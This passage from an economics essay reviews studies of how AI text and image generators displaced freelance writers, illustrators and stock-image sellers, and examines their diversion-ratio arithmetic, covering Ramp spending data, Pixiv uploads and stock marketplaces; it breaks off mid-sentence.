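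Losses grew during the first year. Qiao and colleagues estimate that translators' losses rose from about 7% in January 2023 to about 12% in October. Liu and colleagues found that postings dropped by about 10% at once and by roughly another 5% each month after that, though that calculation has no comparison group, so it would also include any general decline in the market. Because losses grew over time, longer follow-up probably explains some of the difference between the studies. Extending the trend to 2026 would be unwise, however, because Liu and colleagues raise the possibility of a partial recovery as freelancers change trades and clients work out which jobs they still want a person to do.

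In April 2026, Stephany (2026) wrote in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that freelancers with standardised skills were struggling, while those with complex expertise were adapting and using AI themselves. This split is consistent with the early loss of cheap, simple jobs, but it gives no updated number for the calculation.

### Where the missing clients went

These studies estimate how many human jobs disappeared, but not the number of AI outputs to divide that figure by. Liu and colleagues had no data on clients' use of ChatGPT or on the alternatives they considered. Some of the 600 missing jobs may not have gone to AI, since clients could have cancelled projects, used their own staff, or hired the same freelancers directly to avoid the platform's fee. The slump in technology spending after 2022 is a particular concern because technology companies buy a lot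 of code. Liu and colleagues class all programming as exposed, so they could be attributing the effect of smaller software budgets to ChatGPT.

Several results make it unlikely that the slump explains everything. Postings for other exposed work fell about as much as postings for programming. Relative to the least exposed third of submarkets, postings fell 25.8% in the most exposed third and 18.3% in the middle third. Demirci and colleagues also found that postings fell more for the kinds of work that people more often searched for on Google alongside ChatGPT. The slump could still have added to the losses, since technology companies also buy marketing copy and documentation.

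Better-designed studies could separate these explanations. To measure the effect of the slump, a researcher could compare software companies with dentists or restaurants that used to post the same kind of writing job. If the dentists and restaurants cut back just as much, software budgets are probably not the cause. To identify cancelled projects, the researcher could check whether former clients still publish a blog post every week. Sole traders have no employees to take over the work, so a large fall in their postings would be evidence against a shift to in-house staff. Jobs that an employee now does with ChatGPT are harder to classify, because the freelancer has lost the work to AI but a client who is asked in a survey who does the writing now would name the employee.

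Even combined, these checks would rely on inference, because a platform has no record of what clients do after they leave. Company payment records, such as those of the card provider Ramp, can show whether a client that stops spending on a freelance platform starts paying for an AI subscription.

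## Company spending: following money from freelancers to AI

Ramp, an American company, provides payment cards and pays bills for other businesses. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses Ramp's records to follow companies' quarterly spending from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. Stevens, who works at Ramp, counted payments to freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr, and to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Stevens left out companies whose spending was low at the end of the period.

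### What changed in the accounts

Freelance marketplaces received 0.66% of the companies' spending in the last quarter of 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. The share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped using them entirely, according to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*.

Most of the new spending on AI can't have come from freelancers. AI's share of spending rose by 2.85 percentage points while the freelance marketplaces' share fell by 0.52, so AI gained about $5.50 for every $1 that freelancers lost. Companies buy AI for many jobs that they never gave to freelancers, such as helping their own programmers write code.

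To allow for this, Stevens sorted the companies into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces before ChatGPT. A difference-in-differences regression then compares the group that had relied most on freelancers with the group that had relied least. Stevens used the AI purchases of the group that relied least to estimate what the other would have bought anyway.

By the third quarter of 2025, AI's share of spending had risen by 0.8 percentage points more in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, and the freelance marketplaces' share had fallen by about 15 points more. The marketplaces' average share started below 1%, so a 15-point fall must come from companies that put an unusually large part of their Ramp spending into freelancers. These companies may differ from occasional buyers of freelance work, such as a magazine that commissions one picture a month.

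Stevens calculates from these changes that for each $1 less the most exposed group spent on freelancers, it spent about $0.03 more on AI. A middle group spent $0.30 more.

### Why three cents is not a 3% diversion ratio

A diversion ratio counts jobs rather than dollars, and AI does a job for much less money than a freelancer. The $0.03 could therefore represent more than 3% of the lost work.

Suppose two companies each paid freelancers $1,000 a month for ten articles, then both stop hiring them. The first company produces all ten articles with AI at $3 each. The second produces three with AI at $10 each and drops the other seven. Both now spend $30 a month on AI, so their payment records look identical, although AI replaced all of the freelancers' work at the first company and 30% of it at the second.

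Economists call the ratio of the two amounts of money revenue diversion. If the price of j stays the same, then

revenue diversion from j to k = (money k gains) ÷ (money j loses) = unit diversion × (price of k ÷ price of j)

Unit diversion is the ordinary diversion ratio, counted in jobs. Dividing Stevens's two figures by different price ratios gives very different answers:

| Price of AI output, relative to a freelancer's | Unit diversion if revenue diversion is 0.03 | Unit diversion if it is 0.30 |
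|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300% | 3,000% |
| 3% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 10% | 30% | 300% |
| 30% | 10% | 100% |

Figures above 100% must include extra AI outputs that replaced no freelance job, so they can't be diversion ratios.

The table also casts doubt on the middle group's $0.30. Companies in both groups could buy from OpenAI and Anthropic on much the same terms. If AI output cost 10% of a freelancer's price, unit diversion would be a plausible 30% in the most exposed group and an impossible 300% in the middle one. The middle group may have replaced cheaper freelancers, but that seems unlikely to explain a tenfold gap. Much of its extra AI spending probably had nothing to do with freelancers. Ramp suggests that the true number is somewhere between the two figures, but there is no particular reason to expect that if the $0.30 mostly reflects unrelated spending.

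### When freelancers' prices change too

The simple conversion fails if freelancers change their fees. Koh (2025), in *Merger Analysis with Latent Price*, derives the relationship for a small rise in the price of j:

revenue diversion × (1 − 1 ÷ own-price elasticity of j) = unit diversion × (price of k ÷ price of j)

The extra term accounts for the additional revenue a seller earns from the customers who stay after a price increase, which offsets part of the revenue lost from those who leave. With an own-price elasticity of 2, the term is one half, and revenue diversion is twice what the simple formula gives.

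Freelancers facing AI are more likely to cut their fees, which has the opposite effect. Suppose illustrators sell 1,000 commissions at £200, and generators take 100 clients, 60 of whom print an AI picture costing £4. If fees stay the same, illustrators lose £20,000 and AI gains £240. Revenue diversion is 1.2%, and dividing it by the price ratio of 2% gives 60%, the correct share of lost clients who switched to AI. If illustrators also lower their fee to £190 to keep the other 900 clients, they lose £29,000. Revenue diversion falls to 0.8%, and the same conversion gives only 41%, although 60 clients still switched.

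Koh developed revenue diversion for mergers between shops that sell thousands of items, such as supermarkets, where a reliable average price is hard to construct. It works well for mergers because the formula for upward pricing pressure, as a fraction of the price, uses unit diversion multiplied by the price ratio. An economist who knows revenue diversion and profit margins therefore doesn't need to separate unit diversion from the price ratio. To count lost jobs, an economist does have to separate them, which requires the missing prices.

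We also can't assume that the other $0.97 went to another supplier. As Koh points out, revenue diversion ratios need not add up to 100%, because total spending in the market can change. The company with the $3 articles still gets as many articles as before and has $970 left over.

### Data that would settle it

The most useful addition would be the number of jobs each payment covered. A marketplace invoice that lists "four blog posts, $400" gives a price of $100 per post. Companies that pay for AI by the amount of text processed could work out the cost of a post from their usage logs. If an AI post cost $3, a revenue diversion of 0.03 would imply complete replacement, provided all the extra AI spending was for posts.

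A flat subscription is harder to convert into a number of posts, because the price of a post depends on how many the company makes. A $30 subscription costs $3 a post if an employee makes ten and $30 if the employee makes one. The researcher would need to count the posts directly, from the company's website or the AI provider's records, and could do so without using prices.

A survey could also help. Koh mentions surveys that ask customers how they would reallocate their spending. Ramp knows which companies stopped using a marketplace, so it could send them a short questionnaire asking what their last freelancer did and who or what does that work now.

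### How far to trust the three cents

The estimate is questionable even as a ratio of dollars. Stevens's results already show a difference between the exposure groups in the last quarter of 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, which casts doubt on the assumption that the groups would have changed in parallel without it.

The way the groups were formed could by itself produce a fall in freelance spending. A company that hired freelancers for a one-off website redesign in 2022 would rank among the most exposed, and its freelance spending would drop afterwards whether or not AI existed. The finding that more than half of the users stopped has a similar problem, because a fixed list of users can only get shorter. A fair test would sort companies by their freelance spending in late 2021 and check how far the top group's spending had fallen by the middle of 2022, before ChatGPT was available.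 If half of the later fall would have happened without AI, the ratio should be $0.06 instead of $0.03.

Shares of spending can also mislead when companies grow. If a company's total spending doubles while it pays freelancers the same amount, the freelancers' share halves. The share fell 79%, from 0.66% to 0.14%, but if total spending had doubled over the four years, the dollars paid to freelancers would have fallen 58%.

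The AI side of the ratio has errors in both directions. Stevens doesn't count other AI vendors, so a company that replaced an illustrator with a Midjourney subscription appears to have spent nothing on a replacement. But if the most exposed companies bought more AI for other purposes than the least exposed did, the extra counts as a replacement for freelancers. If those companies were mainly young software firms, for example, much of the extra could be for coding. Dropping companies with low final spending adds another bias of unknown size, because a struggling company that cut its freelancers and bought no AI is more likely to be missing.

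Stevens also makes a smaller error, dating ChatGPT's release to October 2022 instead of 30 November. This matters little in quarterly data because both dates fall in the same quarter, though companies had only one month of that quarter to react.

Stevens puts the saving from switching to AI at 20 to 25 times, but $1 divided by $0.03 is 33. Rounding doesn't explain the difference, because any amount that rounds to $0.03 gives a saving of at least 28 times. The regression results, 0.8 points more on AI and 15 points less on freelancers, give about $0.05, or a saving of 19 times, so the estimate is better treated as "a few cents" than as exactly three.

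These figures are true savings only if AI did all the work that freelancers used to do, and they leave out the cost of an employee's time. Suppose an employee who costs $40 an hour spends half an hour prompting the AI for an article and correcting it, and the AI costs $3. The article costs $23 in total, and a freelancer who charged $100 for it would cost about four times as much. The conversion to unit diversion should still leave out the employee's time, because the $0.03 includes only payments to AI companies and the price of AI output has to be measured in the same way.

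### A check against Upwork's own accounts

If businesses in general had cut their marketplace spending by anything like 79%, the drop would show in the marketplaces' reported totals. Upwork (2022) reported that clients spent just over $1 billion in the second quarter of 2022, and that it had about 807,000 active clients. Upwork (2026) reported spending of $1,003 million and 796,000 active clients for the same quarter of 2025. Spending was almost unchanged, before adjusting for inflation.

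Both sets of figures can be right, because Upwork's total includes new clients who replaced those who left, and Ramp's customers probably adopted AI earlier than most businesses. But the comparison is a good reason not to apply Ramp's percentages to freelance work as a whole.

Upwork's decline came later. Client spending fell to $966 million in the second quarter of 2026, and Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said that simpler work was continuing to shift towards automation. Upwork (2026) reported total spending of $914 million for the following quarter, while spending on freelancers with AI skills rose 55% from a year earlier to $112 million. Some of the money that left one group of freelancers may therefore have gone to another, a shift that wouldn't show up in total marketplace spending.

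Companies may also hire freelancers without a marketplace. One reader of *AI's First Substitution*, the newsletter that announced the Ramp results, objected that marketplaces represent only the bottom of the freelance market, and that most companies the reader knew had hired more contractors in the previous two years. The reader admitted that this evidence was anecdotal and suggested using tax records of payments to contractors, which would be a better test.

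### AI purchases and employment

Ramp's economists later studied employees instead of freelancers and found that companies spending heavily on AI hired more people. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's payment records to employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from online professional profiles. Their sample had 21,559 American firms, each with at least five workers and $5,000 a month of spending on Ramp. They counted a much wider range of AI vendors than Stevens had, including sellers of image generators and coding tools.

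A firm became an adopter once it had spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. The researchers then split adopters by AI spending per employee in those three months. The top third averaged about $34 a month per employee and the rest about $3. They compared each adopter with firms in the same spending group that adopted later:

| Change over the first 24 months, on average | Heavy AI spenders | Light AI spenders |
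|---|---|---|
| All employees | +10.2% | −0.6% (not significant) |
| Entry-level employees | +12.0% | −1.7% (not significant) |

The gain among heavy spenders grew from about 7% after six months to 32% after eighteen. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian suggests that AI lets small firms take on work that would once have required new salaries, and that these firms then grow and hire.

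This may be part of it, but 32% is hard to believe as an effect of AI alone. The average heavy spender had 27 employees, so its initial AI bill was about $900 a month. The estimate implies that a year and a half later it had eight or nine more employees than it would otherwise have had. A simpler explanation is that start-ups raise money, then buy AI and hire people in the same few months. Comparing heavy spenders with firms that adopted AI later doesn't solve this problem if those firms also raised money later. Kharazian and colleagues acknowledge that adopters were already growing faster than other firms. Even compared with later adopters, heavy spenders had significantly different total employment in three of the eleven months tested before adoption. The gain was statistically significant in only one sector, information, which includes software and media companies.

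The researchers conclude that people should be sceptical when chief executives blame layoffs on AI. That conclusion goes too far, because we can learn little from a growing software start-up about whether a large employer is cutting staff, or whether the start-up is taking customers from firms that then shrink. Till von Wachter, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) that AI's part in layoffs has been "notoriously hard to pin" down.

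The employment results are consistent with the fall in freelance spending. A company could cancel its freelance writers, hire a junior marketer and give the marketer a ChatGPT subscription. Its headcount and AI bill would both rise, even though the freelancers had lost the work. Ramp could check whether the companies that left the marketplaces were the ones that hired more marketing staff. If they were, some of the freelancers' work went to employees using AI, and the three-cent figure leaves out most of what the replacement cost.

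## Illustration and stock images after image generators

Ramp's payment records don't distinguish freelance illustrations from freelance blog posts. Economists who study images have therefore mostly used data from websites where artists show their work or sell it ready-made. These sites have detailed records of uploads, bookmarks and stock-image sales, but illustrators who work for magazines care mainly about commissions, which almost none of the studies cover.

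### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. On 3 October 2022, the American company Anlatan added an image generator to its writing service, NovelAI, for as little as $10 a month. The generator was unusually good at drawing anime characters. In November, about 22% of new illustration posts on Pixiv were AI-generated, compared with 4% of comics. Characters in a comic need to look the same in every panel, but the generator changed details such as buttons and guitar straps from one picture to the next.

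Kim and colleagues used this difference to estimate how the launch affected human artists. Their data covers April 2021 to March 2023 and includes about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to those of comic artists. They used Poisson regression, which estimates the percentage change in average uploads directly, so the many months when an artist posted nothing don't distort the result as they did in the freelance studies.

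Fewer than 0.5% of the established artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers posted about 90% of the AI content, and those who made illustrations with AI averaged 15 posts a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

Established artists in the study uploaded about 395,000 illustrations without AI in an average month, so a 10% loss is about 40,000 a month. After the launch, people uploaded roughly 125,000 AI illustrations a month, or about three for every missing human one. Artists post on Pixiv largely to find an audience, so nobody would have paid directly for most of the missing pictures, and the ratio is therefore not a displacement rate.

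Artists who earn money from their work are closer to the freelancers in the earlier studies. Kim and colleagues call artists commercial if more than half of their earlier posts linked to a site that sells subscriptions or books, such as Patreon. They report that uploads fell by 14.3% for commercial illustrators and 9.4% for the rest, which seems to show that people with income at stake cut back more. However, the comparison group also changed. Here are the regression results as changes relative to comic artists without commercial links:

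| | Comic artists | Illustrators | Illustrators relative to comic artists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without commercial links | 0% | −9.4% | −9.4% |
| With commercial links | +12.1% | −3.9% | −14.3% |

Commercial illustrators cut their uploads less than other illustrators did. Their estimated loss is larger only because commercial comic artists were posting more. AI may have affected both kinds of commercial artist equally and had an additional effect on illustrators, but comic artists may also have been promoting more books as fairs recovered from the pandemic. In 2022, Comic Market, a huge fair for self-published comics, held its first summer event since the Covid break.

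The 1% of illustrators who had previously posted the most cut their uploads by about 15%, while the half who had posted the least increased theirs by 7%. Kim and colleagues speculate that AI helped less experienced artists with sketches and details. They also warn that studies of popular artists, which have found falls of 21% to 38%, may exaggerate the effect on artists in general.

Viewers' behaviour changed more than artists' did. Bookmarks (saves to a viewer's personal collection) fell by around 30% per illustration relative to comics. Illustrations and comics had already diverged on this measure in the two months before the launch, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the Comic Market, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. If posts fell by 10% and bookmarks per post by 30%, illustrators lost roughly 37% of their total bookmarks (1 − 0.9 × 0.7).

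### Measuring AI entry franchise by franchise

Most pictures on Pixiv are fan art of characters from games, comics and television, and AI users generated pictures of some characters much more often than others. Kim and colleagues used this variation to test whether illustrators lost more where they faced more AI pictures.

They started with the 2,000 tags that artists most often attached to fan art. With the help of chatbots and manual checks, they identified which tags referred to a franchise, so that a picture tagged "Pikachu" counts as Pokémon. They kept the 56 franchises that were the main subject of more than 1,000 artists each and put original work in a category of its own. For each franchise, they then calculated

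AI entry = (monthly AI illustrations after the launch) ÷ (monthly illustrations before the launch)

The numerator includes only AI pictures by newcomers, because established artists might take up AI in response to falling attention. If artists posted 10,000 pictures of a franchise each month before the launch and newcomers added 5,000 AI pictures a month afterwards, AI entry is 0.5. The measure ranged from almost zero for the manga series *Jujutsu Kaisen* to around 0.6 for the video game *Genshin Impact*.

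Next, they assigned each artist to the franchise the artist had drawn most often before the launch. For each franchise, they estimated how much illustrators' uploads fell relative to comic artists' uploads. This removes changes in a franchise's popularity that affect both groups equally, such as a surge after a new game. Finally, they fitted a line through the results, giving more weight to franchises with more artists.

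Illustrators' losses were larger in franchises with more AI entry. An increase in AI entry from 0 to 0.5 is associated with about 7% fewer uploads and 45% fewer bookmarks per post. The link with bookmarks is statistically strong. The link with uploads is weaker, with a p-value of 0.075. If there were no real relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would turn up by chance about 7.5% of the time. Artists may keep posting long after their audience has shrunk, especially if drawing is partly a hobby, so uploads could badly understate lost demand.

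The measure identifies close competitors much as a merger investigator does. Someone who wants a picture of a *Genshin Impact* character will more readily accept an AI picture of that character than one of Pikachu, just as a shopper will more readily switch to a nearby supermarket than to one across the country. Grouping pictures by franchise works like grouping cars in a nested logit model.

But AI entry counts the pictures on offer, so it is closer to a market share than to a diversion ratio. If newcomers added 5,000 pictures to a franchise and nobody looked at them, the measure would still be 0.5. Franchises also differ in ways that could affect illustrators directly. Kim and colleagues note that AI users may favour franchises with more training pictures or more tolerant owners. Illustrators who draw characters from those franchises have more reason to think that a generator learned from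 their work, and some may have stopped posting out of anger even if they had lost no viewers.

Pixiv's data could support a better measure because each bookmark has a date and a user number. Researchers could find the viewers who bookmarked human-made *Genshin Impact* pictures before the launch and see what they bookmarked afterward. The ratio of AI bookmarks gained to human bookmarks lost would be close to a diversion ratio, although bookmarks are free and a viewer can add an AI picture without giving up a human-made one.

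Artists' reactions also suggest that they felt the competition. Before the launch, the 15% of illustrators whose tags AI users favoured most used the most AI-heavy tags about 20% of the time. After it, that share fell by about two percentage points. Part of the fall may be regression to the mean, since the researchers selected this group for having used such tags unusually often. The other 85% used the same tags slightly more after the launch, which is consistent with this explanation.

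### Protest and fear of copying

DeviantArt, another large art site, launched an image generator called DreamUp on 11 November 2022. Artists discovered that their work would be used to train AI by default. Lin (2025), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, compared about 4,400 digital artists who didn't use AI with about 560 makers of crafts such as jewellery and dolls, which an image generator can't produce. The digital artists' posts fell by 21% relative to the craft makers'.

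This looks like about twice the loss on Pixiv, but Lin concludes that artists were hiding their work rather than producing less of it. Among those who also used Instagram, posts fell by 24% on DeviantArt but only 6% on Instagram, and the 6% drop could easily be chance. Falling demand would not easily explain why artists withdrew pictures from one site but kept posting them on the other. Views per picture on DeviantArt also hardly changed. Lin suggests that artists withheld their work out of anger or fear of future competition.

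I mostly agree with this interpretation, but the figures are less decisive than they look. The margin of error for Instagram runs from a fall of about 18% to a rise of about 8%, so Instagram could have seen a real loss too. The sample also includes only artists whose work DeviantArt had featured, who probably had more followers to lose and more work worth copying than most. When Lin limited the influence of a few months of extremely high output, the fall on DeviantArt shrank from 21% to 14%.

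A simpler study, *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024), followed a sample of 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers and found that uploads fell on the professional portfolio site ArtStation but rose on DeviantArt up to October 2023. This doesn't necessarily contradict Lin, because the study had no comparison group, and digital artists' uploads could rise while still falling behind those of craft makers.

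Artists on LOFTER, a Chinese site, also protested against AI. NYU Stern's *When Adding is Subtracting* (2026) describes a study of two art platforms by Huang, Fu and Ghose. Artists became less active on one, apparently LOFTER, after it launched its own image generator, and more active on the other after it banned AI artwork. Artists worried about being replaced, low-quality pictures and copyright.

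A ban on AI pictures could make a site more attractive to artists by removing pictures that compete with theirs for viewers and by reassuring them that the owners are on their side. Researchers could separate these effects by checking how many AI pictures the site had before the ban. If it had hardly any, the ban gave artists little protection from competition, and a rise in activity would mostly reflect their feelings about the policy.

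Pixiv tightened its own rules in May 2023. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) reports that about 4% fewer human artists joined Pixiv in early 2023 than a year earlier, and that the number of newcomers recovered after the change. A 4% difference between two years could easily have another cause. Kim and colleagues' main results cover only established artists, so they leave out these newcomers.

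Protest makes substitution harder to measure because human work disappears without any buyer having chosen AI. It can also cause real losses later. An illustrator who takes down a portfolio to keep it away from AI developers also hides it from art directors, who may then hire someone else or generate a picture.

### A stock-image marketplace that let AI in

Stock-image sites record purchases, so they offer better evidence about buyers. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a marketplace with almost half a billion images and videos. In December 2022 the marketplace said it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and the policy took effect six months later. It didn't allow AI images featuring real brands, because of legal concerns.

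Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market. Their data cover 1,841 terms, 3.3 million images and 62,000 sellers. They compared general terms such as "tennis ball", where AI images could enter, with 395 brand terms such as "Starbucks", where such images mostly could not.

Every image on the marketplace costs the same under a given subscription, so buyers saved no money by picking an AI image. Unusually, any switching must come from how the images look or how easily buyers find them. Where AI is far cheaper than human work, as it is for commissions, price gives buyers another reason to switch.

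The most recent results are in *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg 2026), the summary of a talk. After AI images arrived, sellers uploaded 136% more images, and the number of active sellers rose by 47%. The number of sellers offering human-made images fell by 29%, and they uploaded 15% fewer images. Total sales rose by 82%, but sales of human-made images fell by 28%.

Sales of human-made images fell by a larger percentage than their supply, which is good evidence of substitution. Suppose human sellers used to upload 100 images a month and sell 30, and now upload 85 and sell 22. An image's chance of selling has dropped from 30% to about 26%. If artists had only withdrawn some pictures in protest, we would expect the remaining ones to sell at least as well as before. Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, that AI images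 "look like substitutes for non-AI images".

These figures also allow a rough estimate of the displacement rate. For every 100 images that buyers would have bought without the policy, they bought 182, of which 72 were human-made and 110 were AI. Human sellers lost 28 sales, so about 28 ÷ 110 = 25% of AI sales replaced a human one, and the rest expanded the marketplace. But the answer depends heavily on the version of the study:

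| Version | Total sales | Human-made sales | AI sales that replaced a human one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | +82% | −28% | 25% |
| 2025, main estimate | +48% | −32% | 40% |
| 2025, different sale dates | +13% | −34% | 72% |

The 2025 figures here are converted from logs, so the main estimate of growth in total sales is 48% rather than the 39% Goldberg and Lam reported. The last row is included because they could see whether an image had ever sold but not when. They normally assumed it sold in its first month. When they instead spread sales over later months, using a smaller sample they had checked twice, most of the growth in total sales disappeared.

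The loss to human sellers is about 30% in every row, so that finding seems fairly reliable. The displacement rate varies because nobody knows how many AI images sold. The rate is also approximate, since the percentages are averages over search terms rather than changes in the marketplace's total sales.

Some of the apparent expansion may have come from rival marketplaces. A magazine that used to buy photographs from another site and switched to buying AI images here would count as new business. The true displacement rate for human-made stock images would then be higher than the table suggests. The figures also exclude buyers who left to generate their own pictures.

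The policy may not explain all of the loss to human sellers. Their uploads and sales had already fallen by about 13% in the six months between its announcement and its start. Some sellers may have given up in anticipation. Alternatively, buyers may already have been using Midjourney for general images, such as pictures of tennis balls, which would have reduced sales of those images more than sales of branded ones even without the policy.

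Goldberg and Lam's 2025 results show that human sellers' sales fell by about 38% in the larger markets, compared with 23% in the smaller ones. They warn that human sellers in small, specialised markets are particularly at risk, and AI images did grow fastest there, but those images may mostly serve buyers who previously found nothing suitable.

The researchers have also changed their view of variety. In 2025 they found that AI images made the selection more varied, which would benefit buyers. According to the 2026 summary, AI images cluster heavily around similar characteristics, which may limit their value, while human sellers have moved into niches. Average quality rose by 10% overall and 2% for human-made images, apparently because weaker human sellers left. But Goldberg and Lam's main measure of quality is a computer model's prediction of whether an image would have sold before AI arrived,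 so it doesn't reflect whether buyers have since tired of a style.

### What stock-image customers would buy instead

When Getty Images wanted to buy Shutterstock, Britain's CMA had to decide how closely stock libraries compete with AI. Its *Anticipated Acquisition by Getty Images Holdings, Inc. of Shutterstock, Inc* (2026) put paid stock images and AI-generated images in the same market because a substantial share of customers now used some AI content.

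The CMA also measured diversion by second choice, asking customers what they would have done if their supplier had been unavailable. Of Getty's customers, 39% would have bought from Shutterstock and 12% from Adobe. Of Shutterstock's customers, 44% would have gone to Getty and 15% to Adobe. The two companies were therefore each other's closest competitors, but the CMA did not object to combining their stock businesses, partly because it expected competition from AI to grow substantially. It required only the sale of Shutterstock's news and celebrity pictures. Getty dropped the merger anyway, according to the CMA's *Getty abandons Shutterstock merger plans*.

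The CMA left AI out of its market shares because it had no comparable sales data for companies such as OpenAI. Getty and Shutterstock had proposed using web traffic instead, which would have made OpenAI a larger source of stock images than either of them as early as 2023. The CMA rejected this as unrealistic. Web traffic includes people making images for personal use, such as birthday invitations, so it is a poor measure of where magazines get their pictures.

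Sales of stock images at both companies had been falling since at least 2023, and half of the large customers the CMA spoke to had cut their spending on these images. One had cut its spending with the two companies by nearly 50% in three years. Adobe's stock business had grown relative to the two companies', which makes it more plausible that some of the extra sales in Goldberg and Lam's data came from rival sites.

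For illustrators, someone would need to ask the CMA's question about image generators instead of Getty, to find out whether magazines would hire illustrators if the generators disappeared. Knowing that a magazine would replace Getty with Shutterstock doesn't tell us this.

### Surveys, employment data and agencies

In the Association of Illustrators' 2026 survey, 46% of respondents said they had lost work to AI, up from 32% a year earlier. The increase may partly reflect the wording of the question. If respondents count losses over their whole career, someone who lost a job in 2024 will still say yes in 2026, so the share can rise even in a year with few new losses. Illustrators with a grievance were more likely to respond, but those who had left the trade were less likely to, so the 46% figure may be too high or too low.

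Employment data show much less change. *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, which describes research by the economist Christos Makridis, reports no early collapse in the earnings of American artists in occupations more exposed to AI. Some estimates showed weaker employment growth, but others did not. Hours changed more clearly than pay, which could mean that artists were doing more drafts and experiments for the same money.

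These results are weak evidence about illustrators. Makridis ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and a language model is much more useful to a writer than to an illustrator. An illustrator could rank as barely exposed and still lose half of the year's commissions to Midjourney. Illustrators would then be in the comparison group, and their losses would make the exposed occupations look better off.

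The survey and the employment data could also both be right. Suppose 100 illustrators each expect 40 commissions a year, and 46 of them each lose one to AI. The survey would show that 46% lost work, but only 46 of 4,000 commissions would be gone, about 1%, which is too few for any employment survey to detect. If each of the 46 lost ten commissions, the loss would be 11.5%, but the survey figure would still be 46%. Asking illustrators how many commissions they lost and how many they completed would do more to settle the matter than a larger sample.

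Some illustration agencies did well in 2025, according to AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*. Agents described growing demand for visibly handmade work, and the Central Illustration Agency in London signed a Japanese woodblock printmaker. This is believable, since clients who want to stand out from AI images have a good reason to pay for handmade work. But agents choose whom to represent, and they benefit from telling clients that human work is in fashion. An agency can also grow by taking clients from illustrators who work alone.

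AI Central accepts that making a living as an illustrator became harder in the same year, and expects competent illustrators without a distinctive style to face the most pressure. If that is right, a study of top agencies would find a thriving market and a study of cheap freelance jobs a collapsing one, and neither would be a good guide to how the average illustrator is doing.

### From uploads to commissions

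Illustrators upload work to Pixiv partly to advertise, so changes in the number of uploads are hard to interpret. An illustrator who loses clients might stop posting out of discouragement or post more to find new ones. An illustrator who is fully booked may have no time to post. A 10% fall in uploads is therefore compatible with a fall in commissions, no change, or a rise.

Bookmarks are a better sign of trouble because viewers add them. Pixiv artists depend on attention to sell subscriptions and books and to get paid requests, so a 30% fall in attention per picture will probably cost some of them income. But a fan who bookmarks fewer pictures may still pay for the same subscription, and most art directors presumably don't choose illustrators by their bookmark counts.

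A stock image is made before it has a buyer. Lost sales of stock images show that buyers accept AI pictures for general purposes, and they hurt the people who made the originals. A commissioned picture is made to a brief, often for a client who has already decided that stock won't do. These clients may be less willing than stock buyers to use AI, or more willing, since a generator, unlike a stock library, can work from a brief.

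One study, *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023), does use records of paid commissions, and it found growth. It examined 197,000 orders on a Chinese platform where customers hire artists. Foreign image generators had been hard to use in China, but on 6 October 2022 hackers leaked NovelAI's model, and anyone could then run it for free. The study compared orders for anime characters, which the model could draw, with orders for wallpapers, which it supposedly could not.

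Average prices for character pictures reportedly fell by 64%, while orders rose by 121% and revenue rose by 56%. These can't all be ordinary percentages, because 121% more orders at 64% lower prices would reduce revenue by about 20% (2.21 × 0.36 = 0.80). They are consistent as changes in logs, since −0.64 + 1.21 = 0.57, which is close to the reported 0.56. If they are log changes, prices fell by 47%, orders more than tripled and revenue rose by 75%.

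Artists who had joined before the leak won 97% of the orders after it, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that human artists were the main beneficiaries. But the order data don't show how those artists made the pictures. If they used the leaked model to produce cheap portraits in minutes, the number of commissions could triple while the amount of drawing fell. The fall in the average price may also overstate any cut in individual artists' fees, because most of the new orders were cheap personal ones.

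Commercial orders, which are more like the work a magazine commissions, stayed relatively stable in number, price and revenue. That is mildly reassuring for illustrators, but the data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. The study also compares only two kinds of picture, so anything else that made anime portraits popular that winter would look like an effect of AI.

Pixiv's data could provide a stronger test. The company takes a 10% commission on pictures that fans order through its request service, so it must have records of who paid whom and how much. Researchers could compare paid requests in franchises with high and low AI entry, before and after October 2022. They could also check whether the illustrators who stopped uploading had lost their customers or were busy with paid requests.

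## Matching AI output to a particular worker's product

Even complete records of Pixiv's paid requests would only give an average over many illustrators. If requests fell by 30%, one illustrator might have lost 60% and another nothing, and neither could work out their own loss from the average. To find out how many commissions a particular illustrator lost, a researcher has to know which AI pictures compete with that person's work. Kim and colleagues' grouping by franchise helps narrow this down, but it puts everyone who draws *Genshin Impact* characters in the same group.

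### Turning pictures and text into numbers

Economists usually predict substitution between products from attributes that are easy to record, such as the size of a car. An illustrator's style is much harder to record as numbers. In *Demand Estimation with Text and Image Data*, Compiani, Morozov and Seiler (2025) use neural networks to derive numerical attributes from text and images.

They start with a network that other researchers trained to label photographs as "cup", "sofa" and so on. They remove the last step, which picks the label, and keep the list of several hundred numbers that the network calculates just before it. This list is called an embedding, and pictures that look alike tend to have similar embeddings. Language models produce embeddings of product titles, descriptions and customer reviews in much the same way.

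A choice model can't handle hundreds of numbers per product, so the next step is principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations that vary most among the products being compared. For magazine pictures, one combination might run roughly from loose watercolours to crisp computer drawings, even though the analysis isn't set up to look for that difference.

These combinations, or features, then go into a model of how buyers choose:

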